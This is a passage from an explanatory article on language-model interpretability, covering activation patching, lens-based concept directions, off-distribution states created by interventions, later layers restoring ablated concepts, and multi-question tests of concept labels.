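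Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after copies at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after copies at later ones. The change came near the layer that Gupta and colleagues had identified with the lens, which was the first one where the top tokens were exactly the available options. The two layers also matched in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where the rule placed the transition too late because tokens such as "neutral" and lowercase letters took up some of the lens's top ranks.

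If both prompts end in the same token, copying the state before the first layer changes nothing, while copying it after the last layer always transfers the sentiment answer. The output therefore had to change from letters to sentiment words somewhere in between. Only the location of that change is evidence, and it matched in three of the four models.

The experiment also counts A, B, C and D as one group, so it can't show when the model chooses among them. Copying states between two multiple-choice questions, one with answer B and one with answer C, would show the layer at which the specific choice carries over.

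### States the model would never produce

An edit can create a hidden state unlike any in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. If the normal states are all the points in a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also found unusual states in practice with three common intervention methods.

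An unusual state created by an edit is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers, but it can activate a part of the network that ordinary text never reaches. For example, a unit might raise the logit of "France" only when some value exceeds 10, though that value never exceeds 5 in normal runs. An edit that pushes it to 12 then produces "France" by a route the model doesn't normally use. Stronger edits carry more risk. In the spider example, the original swap gives 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", while doubling its strength gives −3 and 9.

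*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds by activating units that are normally inactive. Liu and Chen added artificial units to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These units were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to edited states. Liu and Chen switched the units off to identify exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions had depended on them to succeed.

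Measuring how far an edited state lies from normal states did not identify these false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Edits that worked through the planted units were often closer to normal states than genuine edits were.

This is a problem for automatic warnings such as the one in *reward-lens* (2026), a library that flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance from normal states exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much each direction usually varies. The threshold also looks far too low. If the states follow a bell curve in 768 dimensions, a typical normal state has a distance of about 28, the square root of 768. Unless the library rescales the distance, it would flag nearly every state.

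Liu and Chen's own check worked better. They rerun the edited model while keeping every later MLP unit within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer. If an edit gives "she" a lead of 4 logits over "he" and this restriction reduces the lead to 1, most of the lead came from unusual activity. The check scored 0.82 or higher when individual planted units left their normal range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of units was unusual.

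Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, using a method that trains a direction to produce the desired answer while excluding the directions most likely to be genuine. Lens directions aren't trained this way, so they may be less prone to this problem, but Liu and Chen did not test them.

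### Later layers can undo an edit

If a researcher removes "Salzburg" at layer 24 only, attention at layer 26 may copy it back from an earlier position. The answer then stays the same even though the model uses the city.

Anthropic's researchers found evidence of this kind of recovery. For 90 two-hop questions, they computed a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part made of at most 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run, the answer changed in 6% of trials. Later layers evidently used the remainder to write the new concept into the lens directions.

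Removing a word from all later layers prevents them from restoring it. But each extra edit moves the hidden states further from normal ones, so a large effect from editing many layers needs controls that edit just as many layers.

### Whether the word is the right label

Even a clean ablation shows only that a direction affects the answer. Suppose a hidden state contains 10 units of "insect" and no "spider", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing the "spider" direction also reduces the state's component along "insect" from 10 to 6.4. If the answer changes, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the state contained "spider".

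Asking several questions after the same edit is a better test of the label. Anthropic's researchers swapped the "France" direction for the "China" direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the matching answer for China each time. A direction that stood only for "Beijing" would not have changed the answer about the continent. Across all the countries they tested, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded.

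In another test, using the sum, replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more likely. The later layers evidently used 63 as a number at a particular step of the calculation, since a direction that merely promoted the token "63" would not produce two different correct results.

In simple prompts about number words, however, none of the 48 swaps worked at normal strength. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the directions the lens can map to tokens, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.
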